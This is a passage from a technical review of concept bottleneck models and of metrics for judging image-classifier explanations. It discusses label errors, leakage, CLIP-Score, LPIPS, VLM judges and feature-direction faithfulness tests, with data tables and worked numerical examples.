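Checking the names directly requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained several CBMs on the features of a small network and measured three things. The first was class accuracy with a trained last layer, which is the usual measure. The second was concept accuracy, which is how often a score correctly shows whether its concept is present. For the third, they replaced the trained last layer with an oracle, the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the oracle should classify accurately from them.

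| Source of the concept labels | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with the oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (Label-free CBM) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector (VLG-CBM) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

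Class accuracy is almost perfect in every row, so it doesn't show which models have the right names for their concepts. With CLIP's labels, the concept scores are right barely more than half the time. The detector-based model has a concept accuracy of 0.85, but the oracle's accuracy is only 0.04, close to the 0.03 expected from guessing among 36 classes.

The likely reason is that most concepts are absent from any given picture. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed concepts that were present. A model that learns to mark concepts absent too often can still be right about most of them, but the oracle needs the correct shape, colour and texture to find the class. Another model, which had learned its concepts from pictures of several similar objects, had a concept accuracy of only 0.70, but the oracle got 0.99 with its scores. Those scores were probably in the right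 order but on the wrong side of the cut-off. Concept accuracy is therefore a better test than class accuracy, but it isn't enough on its own either.

The last row shows a different problem. Some CBMs learn concepts from a separate set of annotated images. The network can represent stripes in an abstract pattern quite differently from stripes on a small square, so a concept of stripes learned from the pattern may not work on the square.

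Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check for this that needs no concept labels for the new images. They train a simple classifier to predict from an image's features which of the two collections the image came from. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimated divergence between the collections is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no errors. On Elements, the correlation between this estimate and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9.

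### Why random mistakes do less harm

The model trained on labels with 25% random errors did far better than the one trained on CLIP's labels, because CLIP's errors correlate with other things in the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water.

As an invented case, take 400 pictures: 100 of boats on water, 100 of boats on land, 100 of water without boats, and 100 with neither. The classifier has one feature that is 1 for a boat and another that is 1 for water. A careless labeller answers "boat" for every picture with water, which makes 100 labels wrong. The best linear fit to these labels is

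boat score = 0.25 + 0.5 × boat + 0.5 × water

An empty lake now gets 0.75, the same as a boat on a trailer.

A second labeller also gets 100 labels wrong, but at random, with 25 in each group. The best fit is then

boat score = 0.25 + 0.5 × boat

Every picture with a boat gets 0.75 and every other picture gets 0.25, so the score still separates the two groups perfectly. Among pictures with water, the 25 missed boats and the 25 boats reported where there are none cancel out, so giving water weight would not improve the fit.

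For a broad family of concept layers, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that label errors do no harm if, for every feature, the product of error and feature averages zero over the images. This condition is stricter than necessary. The random errors in the example violate it for the boat feature, because they lower the labels of pictures with boats and raise the labels of the others. But these errors only compress the score and don't change which pictures score highest.

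They also rank the labellers by the correlation between errors and features. By this criterion they prefer Grounding DINO, which has the lowest average at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the oracle did worst by far with Grounding DINO's concepts. Although the correlation can show that errors are systematic, small differences in it evidently don't predict how much damage the errors do.

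### From drawings to photographs

Elements probably exaggerates the problem, because its coloured shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO mostly learned from. But the same kind of error also occurs with photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the labellers' answers on CUB with human annotations for 50 bird attributes. The errors of all three labellers correlated with the classifier's features, whereas flipping 40% of the human labels at random produced only the few correlations expected by chance. They didn't repeat the oracle test on CUB.

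The comparison by Debole and colleagues mentioned in the previous section gives more direct evidence. It covers three data sets with human concept labels:

- Shapes3d contains rendered scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour.
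- CUB has 112 concepts for 200 bird species.

Every model used the same human-written concept list, so the results can't be due to a bad LLM-written list. The table includes a standard CBM trained on the human labels. Class F1 combines precision and recall for the class labels.

| Data set | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC, 2025 | Concept AUC, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3d | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
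| Shapes3d | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Shapes3d | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Shapes3d | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CUB | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
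| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The 2025 paper describes its AUC as the area under the ROC curve, the measure CoSy also uses, for which guessing gives 0.5. Label-free CBM's 0.31 on Shapes3d would mean that its scores tend to be higher when a concept is absent than when it is present. But *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72 for what appears to be the same model, with the same class F1 of 0.96.

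The lower numbers look more like areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about the share of positive labels, or 14% on Shapes3d. If so, the 0.31 is not worse than chance, and both columns show that the concept scores carry some information about the named concepts, but much less than those of a model with human labels.

The most striking case is Label-free CBM on CUB, where class F1 almost equals that of the model with human labels but concept AUC is 0.45, no better than guessing. The low AUC may partly reflect a training problem in this experiment, because Label-free CBM learns to imitate CLIP's scores, and LaBo, which uses those scores directly, reached 0.66. Even so, the model could identify bird species from scores that were almost unrelated to the attributes they were named after.

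VLG-CBM does much better on CUB because its labels are more accurate there. Grounding DINO's labels had an average precision of 97% and recall of 90% on CUB, compared with 18% and 64% on Shapes3d. The class label may have helped, since VLG-CBM's detector usually checks only the concepts listed for the picture's own class. On CelebA, which also consists of ordinary photographs, precision was 56% and recall was 54%.

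The failures on drawings are therefore partly due to unfamiliar images, but classifiers also combine accurate class predictions with inaccurate concept scores on photographs. Nobody knows how often this happens with LLM-written concept banks for ImageNet, because there are no human labels for thousands of such concepts. Newer labellers would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be systematic.

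### What leakage is

On CelebA, Label-free CBM predicted gender better than the model trained on human concept labels. Its scores therefore seem to contain useful information that the human labels lack, which is called leakage. A score can leak even if it is always right about its concept. For example, if an "orange breast" score is 2.1 for every brambling and 2.0 for every robin, both values correctly mean "present", but the last layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

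Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates two forms of leakage. A score may carry more information about another concept than the true labels do, or more information about the class. Formally, the second form occurs when

I(score; class) > I(true concept; class)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

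Mutual information is hard to calculate for continuous scores, so the 2025 comparison by Debole and colleagues uses a simpler measure:

1. Order the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Take the first concept. Train one simple classifier to predict the class from its true labels and another to predict it from the model's scores.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. Count a negative gap as zero.
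4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to the full list.
5. Average the gaps, then divide by the largest average that was possible, which is 1 minus the average F1 with true labels.

Suppose three concepts predict the class with F1 values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 when using true labels, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 when using the model's scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.167. The average F1 with true labels is 0.667, so the largest possible average gap is 0.333. Dividing 0.167 by 0.333 gives a leakage of 0.5. The first gap is the strongest sign of leakage, because a nearly irrelevant concept shouldn't predict the class that well.

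On Shapes3d, leakage was 0.64 for Label-free CBM and 0.81 for LaBo. On CelebA, it was 0.92 for VLG-CBM, and even the CBM with human labels had leakage of 0.41. On CUB, leakage was 0.02 or less for all three models without human labels.

Leakage can be low even when concept scores don't match their names. On CUB, Label-free CBM's leakage was only 0.01, although its scores barely matched the named attributes. Leakage counts only information beyond what the true attribute labels provide, and CUB's labels are enough to infer the species, so the scores can add little. For example, if the "red head" score actually tracks wing shape, and wing shape is no more informative than head colour, the measured leakage is zero even though the name is wrong.

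Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores together. The leakage is the drop in uncertainty about the class from the first classifier to the second. If the first always gives the correct class a probability of 50%, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the second always gives it 80%, the uncertainty is 0.32 bits, so the leakage is 0.68 bits.

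In simulations, their estimates fell as they reduced the true leakage, most reliably when the two classifiers used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so small values mean little. The measure also has the same blind spot on data like CUB, where the true concepts determine the class and leave no uncertainty to reduce.

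### Correcting the scores

Correcting a CBM's concepts should improve its predictions. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with their cartoon robots, which come in two types. Setting every concept to its true value raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% for a standard CBM that had learned the right concepts from true labels. For a Label-free CBM with CLIP's labels, the same correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With LLM-written concepts, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

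Wrong names could explain this drop, since the last layer had learned to use the old scores and not the true concepts. But Skirzyński and colleagues also tried rounding each model's own concept probabilities to "present" or "absent" before passing them to the last layer. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts for the robot, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact sizes of the scores, which is leakage. They report the same drop after corrections on two real data sets, so it isn't limited to cartoons.

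Rounding the scores needs no human labels, so anyone with a CBM can run this test. But a model that passes may still have wrong concept names, because rounding doesn't reveal whether a "boat" score responds to boats or to water.

### The case for leakage

Critics of leakage say it makes corrections unpredictable, prevents readers from reconstructing the model's reasoning, and helps models learn shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are almost always incomplete. If a list lacks "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts can't recognise reptiles well. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for an explanation without leakage, and that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general.

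Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's internal representation keeps the information about the class that the listed concepts miss, and stores each concept's own information in a separate part that a person can change. To encourage this, training also penalises the model for predicting the wrong class after someone has set all its concepts to their true values.

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A CBM with almost no leakage reached 47.61% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units, trained with the new penalty, reached 73.31%. The larger model's concept AUC was about the same, at 0.94, and correcting its concepts still helped. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.45 for two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the penalty,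 the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that not all leaky models do, and several gained almost nothing from corrections until they were trained with the penalty.

There is weaker evidence that such a model's explanation is faithful. The unnamed units made the model about 26 points more accurate, so they must decide many of its predictions, but a list of named concepts leaves them out. Comparing only the five largest weights can't reveal this, because hundreds of small contributions can add up to more than the large ones, as they did in the LaBo bird example in the previous section. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that a non-leaky model with the same concepts would explain no more. That seems reasonable if the explanation also includes how much of the logit came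 from unnamed units.

The defence doesn't extend easily to Label-free CBM and similar models, because their extra information is inside the named scores, so nobody can list it separately, and correcting a score destroys it. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the claim that leakage harms interpretability can't be falsified until someone defines interpretability. But leakage can make the "orange breast" score raise the logit for reasons other than an orange breast, and whether that happened is a definite question even without a definition of interpretability.

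### Binary scores and human labels

One remedy is to pass only "present" or "absent" to the last layer. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) compared CBMs of both types, trained on concept labels. Class accuracy on CUB was 67.26% with binary concepts and 67.54% with probabilities. On CIFAR-100, it was 38.02% with binary concepts and 39.33% with probabilities.

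Park's own model also uses binary concepts, but it groups images into hidden types, each with a typical combination of concepts. If a person corrects "black crown" to present, the model treats types with black crowns as more likely and updates related concepts such as "black throat". The model reached 72.35% accuracy on CUB, so using binary concepts need not lower accuracy. Park reports that the model has no leakage.

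Leakage is still possible with binary scores. Eight yes-or-no answers allow 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code. If the concept layer is trained to help predict the right class, some of its answers could become part of such a code. Using binary scores also doesn't correct wrong labels.

Human labels can make concept scores match their names, and *Concepts Worth Having* shows that a few may be enough. Its method, VH-CBM, uses labels for 340 images and predicts a new image's concepts from labelled images with similar CLIP or DINOv3 vectors. People label the concepts whose predictions are least certain. The table shows the average F1 for concepts, including on Derma, a dataset of skin lesion photographs.

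| Data set | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | CBM with all human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On Shapes3d, the 340 images are only 0.71% of the training set. The method may matter less than the labels, since a linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled images did equally well on CelebA and Derma with DINOv3's vectors. CLIP's image vectors evidently contain much of the information about these concepts, even where matching them with text gives poor labels.

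An LLM may not be a good substitute for people in correcting concepts. In the robot experiments, an LLM and a simulated expert each identified about 80% of the concepts correctly. But the simulated expert's corrections gave the standard CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the LLM's gave 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, while the LLM's were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

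The number of answers needed also grows with the length of the concept list. Labelling every CUB concept in 340 pictures would take 38,080 answers, though VH-CBM avoids some of these by selecting which labels to request. A bank of 4,500 ImageNet concepts would require about 1.5 million answers for the same number of pictures. Labelling only the concepts that appear most often in the model's explanations would be more practical. Even a few hundred labelled pictures would show how often each of those concepts' scores is right, whichever CBM produced them.

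## Scoring an explanation by how well it fits the image

Human labels can show whether a concept score is right, but nobody has labels for every phrase or sentence that an explanation method might produce. So researchers have mostly used automatic scores that measure how well the text fits the image. These scores are easy to compute, but only one of the three in common use involves the classifier.

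### The three scores

CLIP-Score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the explanation, sometimes multiplied by a constant. A higher score means a better match.

LPIPS compares two images, so Stable Diffusion first generates an image from the text of the explanation. LPIPS then measures how much this image differs from the original, using the internal features of a small network adjusted to agree with human judgements of similarity. A lower score means a better fit.

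Feature cosine compares the same generated picture with the original by passing both through the classifier being explained and taking the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. Sammani and Deligiannis, who used all three scores to evaluate their zero-shot sentences, reason that a picture generated from a faithful explanation should activate the same features as the original.

This makes feature cosine the most promising of the three, but it counts every feature, whether or not the last layer uses it. In the toy classifier from the first section, the photograph had features [2, 1, 3] and the brambling weights were [2, 1, 0], with the last entry standing for seeds. Suppose the generator draws an orange bird without seeds for one explanation, and a duller bird among seeds for another:

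| Explanation | Features of the generated picture | Feature cosine | Brambling logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| orange mottled plumage | [2, 1, 0] | 0.60 | 5 |
| birdseed | [1, 1, 3] | 0.97 | 3 |

The photograph's own logit was 5, so the first picture preserves all the evidence for "brambling". "Birdseed" still scores much higher, because the seeds make up much of the feature vector. Feature cosine therefore tests what the classifier represents more than what its prediction depends on.

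### Scores for the zero-shot sentences

Sammani and Deligiannis compared their method with two supervised models, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, each with and without extra training on captions. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Score | Four supervised models | Zero-shot method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-Score (higher is better) | 28.38 to 28.53 | 30.56 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet (lower is better) | 0.716 to 0.721 | 0.706 |
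| LPIPS with SqueezeNet (lower is better) | 0.620 to 0.624 | 0.614 |
| Feature cosine (higher is better) | 0.703 to 0.710 | 0.708 |

The zero-shot method scores highest on the metrics that don't use the classifier and roughly the same as the other methods on the one that does. For transformers, its feature cosine is lower, at 0.314 against 0.354 to 0.362 for DINOv2-B and 0.372 against 0.427 to 0.440 for BEiT-L/16. For each of the nine classifiers in the paper's two tables, at least one supervised model has a higher feature cosine.

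Sammani and Deligiannis discount this result because cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. But their method also uses cosine similarity as a guide when generating explanations, so the objection applies to the explanations as well as to the test.

A more basic problem is that CLIP-Score is computed from only an image and a text, so it doesn't fall when a model gives the same explanation for every classifier. NLX-GPT scores 28.53 for all five classifiers in the main table, including ResNet-50, and for the four in the appendix. The other three supervised models' scores don't change either. These models write their explanations from CLIP's features of the image, so they presumably produced the same sentences each time. If someone swapped the explanations for two classifiers that had given a photograph the same label, their average score would be unchanged.

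The repeated sentences also show how noisy LPIPS is. LPIPS doesn't use the classifier, so identical sentences should get identical scores in all nine comparisons. But the captioned version of Uni-NLX scores from 0.715 to 0.723 with AlexNet, probably because Stable Diffusion draws a different picture each time. The zero-shot method's lead of 0.010 over the best supervised model for ResNet-50 is only slightly larger than this range. For BEiT-L/16, the two are practically tied, with 0.716 for the zero-shot method and 0.715 for the best supervised model.

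### Choosing and judging with the same score

The zero-shot method's lead on CLIP-Score has another weakness. The method writes 20 sentences per image and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score. Sammani and Deligiannis then use the same score to compare that sentence with the supervised models' sentences, which were not selected this way.

Taking the best of 20 raises the average even if the method has no other advantage. If the 20 scores for an image were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The lead for ResNet-50 is 2.03 points, so a standard deviation of about 1.1 points among the sentences would be enough to produce the whole lead. The real sentences aren't independent, since each run keeps adjusting the same prefix, and the paper doesn't give the spread of their scores. I think selection probably explains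 a good part of the lead, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much.

This is easy to check, either by scoring a sentence picked at random from the 20 or by having each supervised model generate 20 sentences and keeping the one with the highest CLIP-Score.

The supervised models are also at a disadvantage because their training data includes features that no photograph shows, such as a bald eagle's eyesight. An explanation that mentions such features will match a photograph less well than an ordinary caption would. Sammani and Deligiannis say their own output can be regarded as "faithful image captioning", and they also tested their method as a captioner. With ResNet-50's features, it slightly outscored two earlier zero-shot captioning systems on CIDEr. Good captions are likely to get good CLIP-Scores regardless of what the classifier relied on.

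### Comparing the text with a synthetic image

Yamauchi and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they evaluated TEXTER. They argue that comparing an explanation with the original image only tests how well it describes the image. They therefore compared it with TEXTER's synthetic concept image. On 100 PASCAL VOC photographs with ResNet-50, TEXTER had a CLIP-Score of 0.2271, compared with 0.2073 for Text-To-Concept and 0.2050 for phrases picked at random. (These scores are on a scale where a perfect match is 1.)

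But this test strongly favours TEXTER. TEXTER picks its phrases to match the concept image, using an aligner trained to imitate CLIP's image encoder, and the test then measures the same match with CLIP's image encoder itself. Text-To-Concept picks its phrases to match the original photograph instead, so TEXTER should win unless its aligner is poor.

An appendix to the TEXTER paper shows how much the choice of image matters by scoring the same three methods on ImageNet photographs in both ways. The table gives the CLIP-Scores for ResNet-50.

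| Method | Against TEXTER's concept images | Against the original photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random phrases | 0.2306 | 0.3079 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.2309 | 0.3174 |
| TEXTER | 0.2376 | 0.3108 |

Each method outscores the other on the kind of image it used to choose its phrases, for all five classifiers. Yamauchi and colleagues see the two results as complementary, with concept images used to measure fit to the decision and photographs to measure fit to the visible content. This assumes that the concept image correctly shows what drove the decision, which is the part of TEXTER that most needs testing. If the concept image for "cat" showed whisker spots when the classifier had relied on the ears, "whisker spots" would still score well.

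The differences are also small, partly because every text includes the class name. The CLIP-Score template is "a photo of [class] showing [phrases]", so even a text with random phrases contains the most informative word. The differences are larger on PASCAL VOC, where the pooled bank lets the other methods pick phrases about a car for the label "person", and these match a concept image for "person" poorly.

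Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these scores directly measures whether the text reflects the evidence the classifier used. Their later results with FaithTrace support this caution. TEXTER had the best CLIP-Score against concept images for the transformer DINO ViT-S/8. But for the same classifier, TEXTER's top phrase had a negative directional score in 62.5% of cases, even more often than Text-To-Concept's.

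### How well CLIP-Score detects false details

CLIP-Score is only partly reliable, even as a test of whether a phrase is true of the picture. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) took 37 accurate image descriptions and had GPT-4o-mini write three false versions of each, changing one detail each time. The paper used CLIP-Score to rank how well each description picked out its own image, and the average rank worsened from 17.05 for the accurate descriptions to 30.91 for the false ones. A single false detail does affect the score, at least on average over these descriptions.

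Some kinds of error are harder for CLIP-Score to detect. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), which uses CLIP-Score to evaluate generated images, warns that the score is insensitive to wrong spatial relationships and to attributes assigned to the wrong object. The score also largely ignores word order and negation, and favours large or central objects. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives examples in which CLIP-Score detects an irrelevant caption but misses errors in the number and position of the dogs in a picture.

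Assigning an attribute to the wrong object is the most important error here, because concept phrases often combine a colour with a part. For a bird with an orange breast and a black head, "orange head" might score nearly as well as "orange breast".

### Language models as judges

A VLM can give a more detailed assessment than one similarity score. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four VLMs classify images from a few labelled examples and explain their answers in four forms, from free text to statements in formal logic. Asking for explanations also affected accuracy, which fell from 93.8% without an explanation to 90.1% with formal logic.

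A separate model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, acted as the judge and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. It received the image, the candidate classes, the predicted class and the explanation. To check the ratings, three researchers scored 192 of the explanations using the same instructions, with two of them scoring each explanation. The table shows the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows the correlation between the judge's ratings and those of a second judge, from the Qwen family, on 3,504 explanations.

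| Quality | What a top rating requires | Agreement with people | Agreement with second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual groundedness | mentions everything relevant in the image | 0.741 | 0.456 |
| Comprehensibility | is easy to read | 0.732 | 0.691 |
| Instruction following | keeps to the requested format | 0.729 | 0.246 |
| Local discriminativeness | cites features that separate the predicted class from the alternatives | 0.656 | 0.536 |
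| Logical coherence | forms a valid deduction | 0.624 | 0.411 |
| Specificity | gives precise details | 0.607 | 0.549 |
| Conciseness | has nothing unnecessary | 0.498 | 0.445 |
| Hallucination free | makes only claims that the image confirms | 0.376 | 0.339 |
| Concept counting | gets every number right | 0.234 | 0.169 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat 0.60 as substantial agreement, which six of the nine qualities reach. But "hallucination free", the quality closest to whether an explanation is true of the picture, falls short. They attribute this to most explanations scoring near 5, which leaves little difference to rank them by. That is reasonable, since the judge's ratings differed from the human average by only about half a point. Still, this judge is a poor guide to which of two mostly accurate explanations is more accurate.

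Textual groundedness, the quality with the best agreement, is a bad standard for explaining a classifier because it lowers the rating for every relevant thing in the image that the explanation leaves out. The explanation "orange mottled plumage" would lose points for not mentioning the seeds, even if the seeds had no effect on the label. The human check shows that the judge often rates explanations as people do, but those people had no access to the models' internals either. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies equally to a judge that imitates those judgements.

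A fluent explanation can also make a judge more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 VLMs whether answers to questions about images were correct. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when the same answers came with a short justification, and 28.6% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. After seeing a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect".

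The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with an explanation and 23.3% without. Cai and colleagues therefore conclude that explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Generic text that wasn't specific to the answer made the judges slightly stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so the problem may not affect every strong model.

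The study tested judgements of answers rather than ratings of explanations, but a judge that accepts a wrong answer because of a plausible justification has probably also failed to check the justification against the image. Sieker and colleagues found a similar effect in people.

### When the classifier is wrong

At best, these scores show that a phrase is true of the picture, which is the presence claim from the first section. True phrases about the object are at least plausible reasons for a correct classification, but scoring by fit can penalize a good explanation of an incorrect one.

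For the image of an astronaut labelled "shovel", the phrase "lunar surface" would probably get a higher CLIP-Score than "ski pants" without explaining anything about shovels. A judge that treats the image as the source of truth would count "ski pants" as a hallucination.

Including the class name makes this worse. With TEXTER's template, the explanation for the misclassified jay would become "a photo of little blue heron showing wetland habitat". The picture contains no heron, so the text starts with a false claim. Every method's explanation would include the same false name, but classifiers that make more mistakes would get lower average scores, even if their explanations were equally faithful.

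The judge's ratings may show a similar effect. In Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' study, local discriminativeness was the quality most consistently associated with correct predictions. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35 for every format except formal logic, where it was 0.21. They take this to mean that a model that finds the distinguishing features can both classify correctly and describe those features. But the judge was also given the image and the predicted class. When the label was wrong, it may have detected the mistake and given a low rating to features that don't distinguish the class, even if the model had based its prediction on them.

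Feature cosine could in principle work better on the classifier's mistakes, because it compares images as the classifier represents them. For the leatherback turtle labelled "volcano", a generated picture of a bright red glow might produce features close to those of the turtle photo, even though the two look nothing alike to a person. But, as with the sentences about lava, a picture of an ordinary volcano might score just as well, so a high score would not show whether the red glow caused the mistake.

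## Scoring an explanation by changing features or images

Testing whether the attribute in an explanation affected the label requires changing that attribute and checking whether the classifier's output changes. Researchers change either the feature vector z, which takes a single addition, or the photograph, where it is much harder to change one attribute without altering others.

### Moving the features toward a phrase

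Yamauchi and colleagues published two feature-space tests along with FaithTrace. Both use v̂_t, the direction that FaithTrace assigns to phrase t in the classifier's feature space.

One test is the directional score, which is the slope of the predicted class's logit along v̂_t. FaithTrace also uses this score for ranking. Yamauchi and colleagues average it over many images and also report the negative rate, the share of images for which a tiny step toward the phrase lowers the logit.

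The other test, the influence curve, takes larger steps and accounts for rival classes. It starts from the margin m, which is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, and squashes it to a number between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

It then moves z by a distance α in both directions:

insertion = q(z + αv̂_t) − q(z)

deletion = q(z) − q(z − αv̂_t)

Insertion is positive if moving toward the phrase strengthens the prediction, and deletion is positive if moving away weakens it. Yamauchi and colleagues measure both at steps of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% of the length of z, then add up the six values of each kind.

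The table shows the results for each method's top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The random phrases come from the same banks as the others.

| Method | Mean directional score | Negative rate | Insertion, summed | Deletion, summed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random phrases | −0.041 | 0.855 | −0.0002 | 0.0073 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 0.390 | −0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 0.254 | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
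| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

FaithTrace also leads on all four measures for the other four classifiers, but the effects on q are small. An insertion total of 0.0373 over six steps is an average rise of about 0.6 percentage points. This may be partly because q is already close to 1 when the classifier is confident, which leaves little room for a rise.

### Selecting and scoring with the same number

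FaithTrace picks the phrases with the highest directional scores, so no method using the same phrase bank can beat it on that score. The size of its lead shows how much the other methods' choices differ from FaithTrace's, but not which choices are more faithful.

The influence curves are only slightly more independent. With a linear last layer, moving z by α along v̂_t changes the logit by exactly α times the directional score, so larger steps add information only about the rival classes. Both tests also take v̂_t from the aligner that FaithTrace used to select the phrase. If the aligner gives "wetland habitat" a direction that represents herons instead, FaithTrace will pick the phrase because of this mistake, and it will score well on both tests.

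Text-To-Concept and TEXTER don't select by directional score, so their results are more informative. On ResNet-50, both have far lower negative rates than random phrases, and TEXTER does better than Text-To-Concept. On the transformer DINO ViT-S/8, Text-To-Concept does better, with a mean score of 0.003 compared with −0.008 for TEXTER. Both methods use the same aligner as the test, so shared errors could explain some of their advantage over random phrases.

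A fairer comparison would use the first aligner to select phrases and a second, trained to match a different vision-language model, to score them. If FaithTrace's lead shrank a lot, much of it came from quirks of the first aligner. Using a second aligner wouldn't remove associations that both vision-language models had learned, such as the one between herons and wetlands.

### A higher logit with a smaller lead

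The directional score and the influence curves sometimes differ on whether a phrase supports the prediction. The next table shows both for each method's top three phrases.

| Classifier | Text-To-Concept: directional score | Text-To-Concept: insertion | TEXTER: directional score | TEXTER: insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.012 | −0.0092 | 0.046 | 0.0159 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.021 | 0.0099 |
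| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.237 | −0.0559 | 0.393 | −0.0424 |
| ViT | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 0.045 | 0.0028 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | −0.001 | −0.0832 | −0.009 | −0.0737 |

On ResNet-18, moving toward Text-To-Concept's phrases raises the predicted class's logit on average but reduces q. Both methods show the same pattern on DINO ResNet-50. A phrase that fits many birds could cause this pattern by raising a rival bird's logit more than the predicted one's. In the earlier two-entry example, a 32% step toward phrase B has this effect, cutting the margin over the rival from 1 to 0.36 and giving an insertion value of −0.14.

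The averages may exaggerate the disagreement. Directional scores have no upper limit, so a few very high ones can make the mean positive, whereas q can't change by more than 1.

The margin also introduces a bias, because a step in almost any direction raises some rival's logit. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 5 and two rivals have logits of 4. A step along v̂_t leaves the predicted class's logit unchanged, raises one rival's by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. A step in the opposite direction does the reverse. Either step reduces the margin from 1 to 0 and q from 0.73 to 0.50. The phrase therefore gets an insertion value of −0.23 and a deletion value of +0.23, although it has no effect on the predicted class's logit.

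When the last layer is linear, the deletion value for the predicted class is provably never smaller than the insertion value. This helps explain why random phrases have positive deletion totals on all five classifiers, even though moving away from them usually raises the logit. A deletion total is therefore meaningful only when compared with the total for random phrases.

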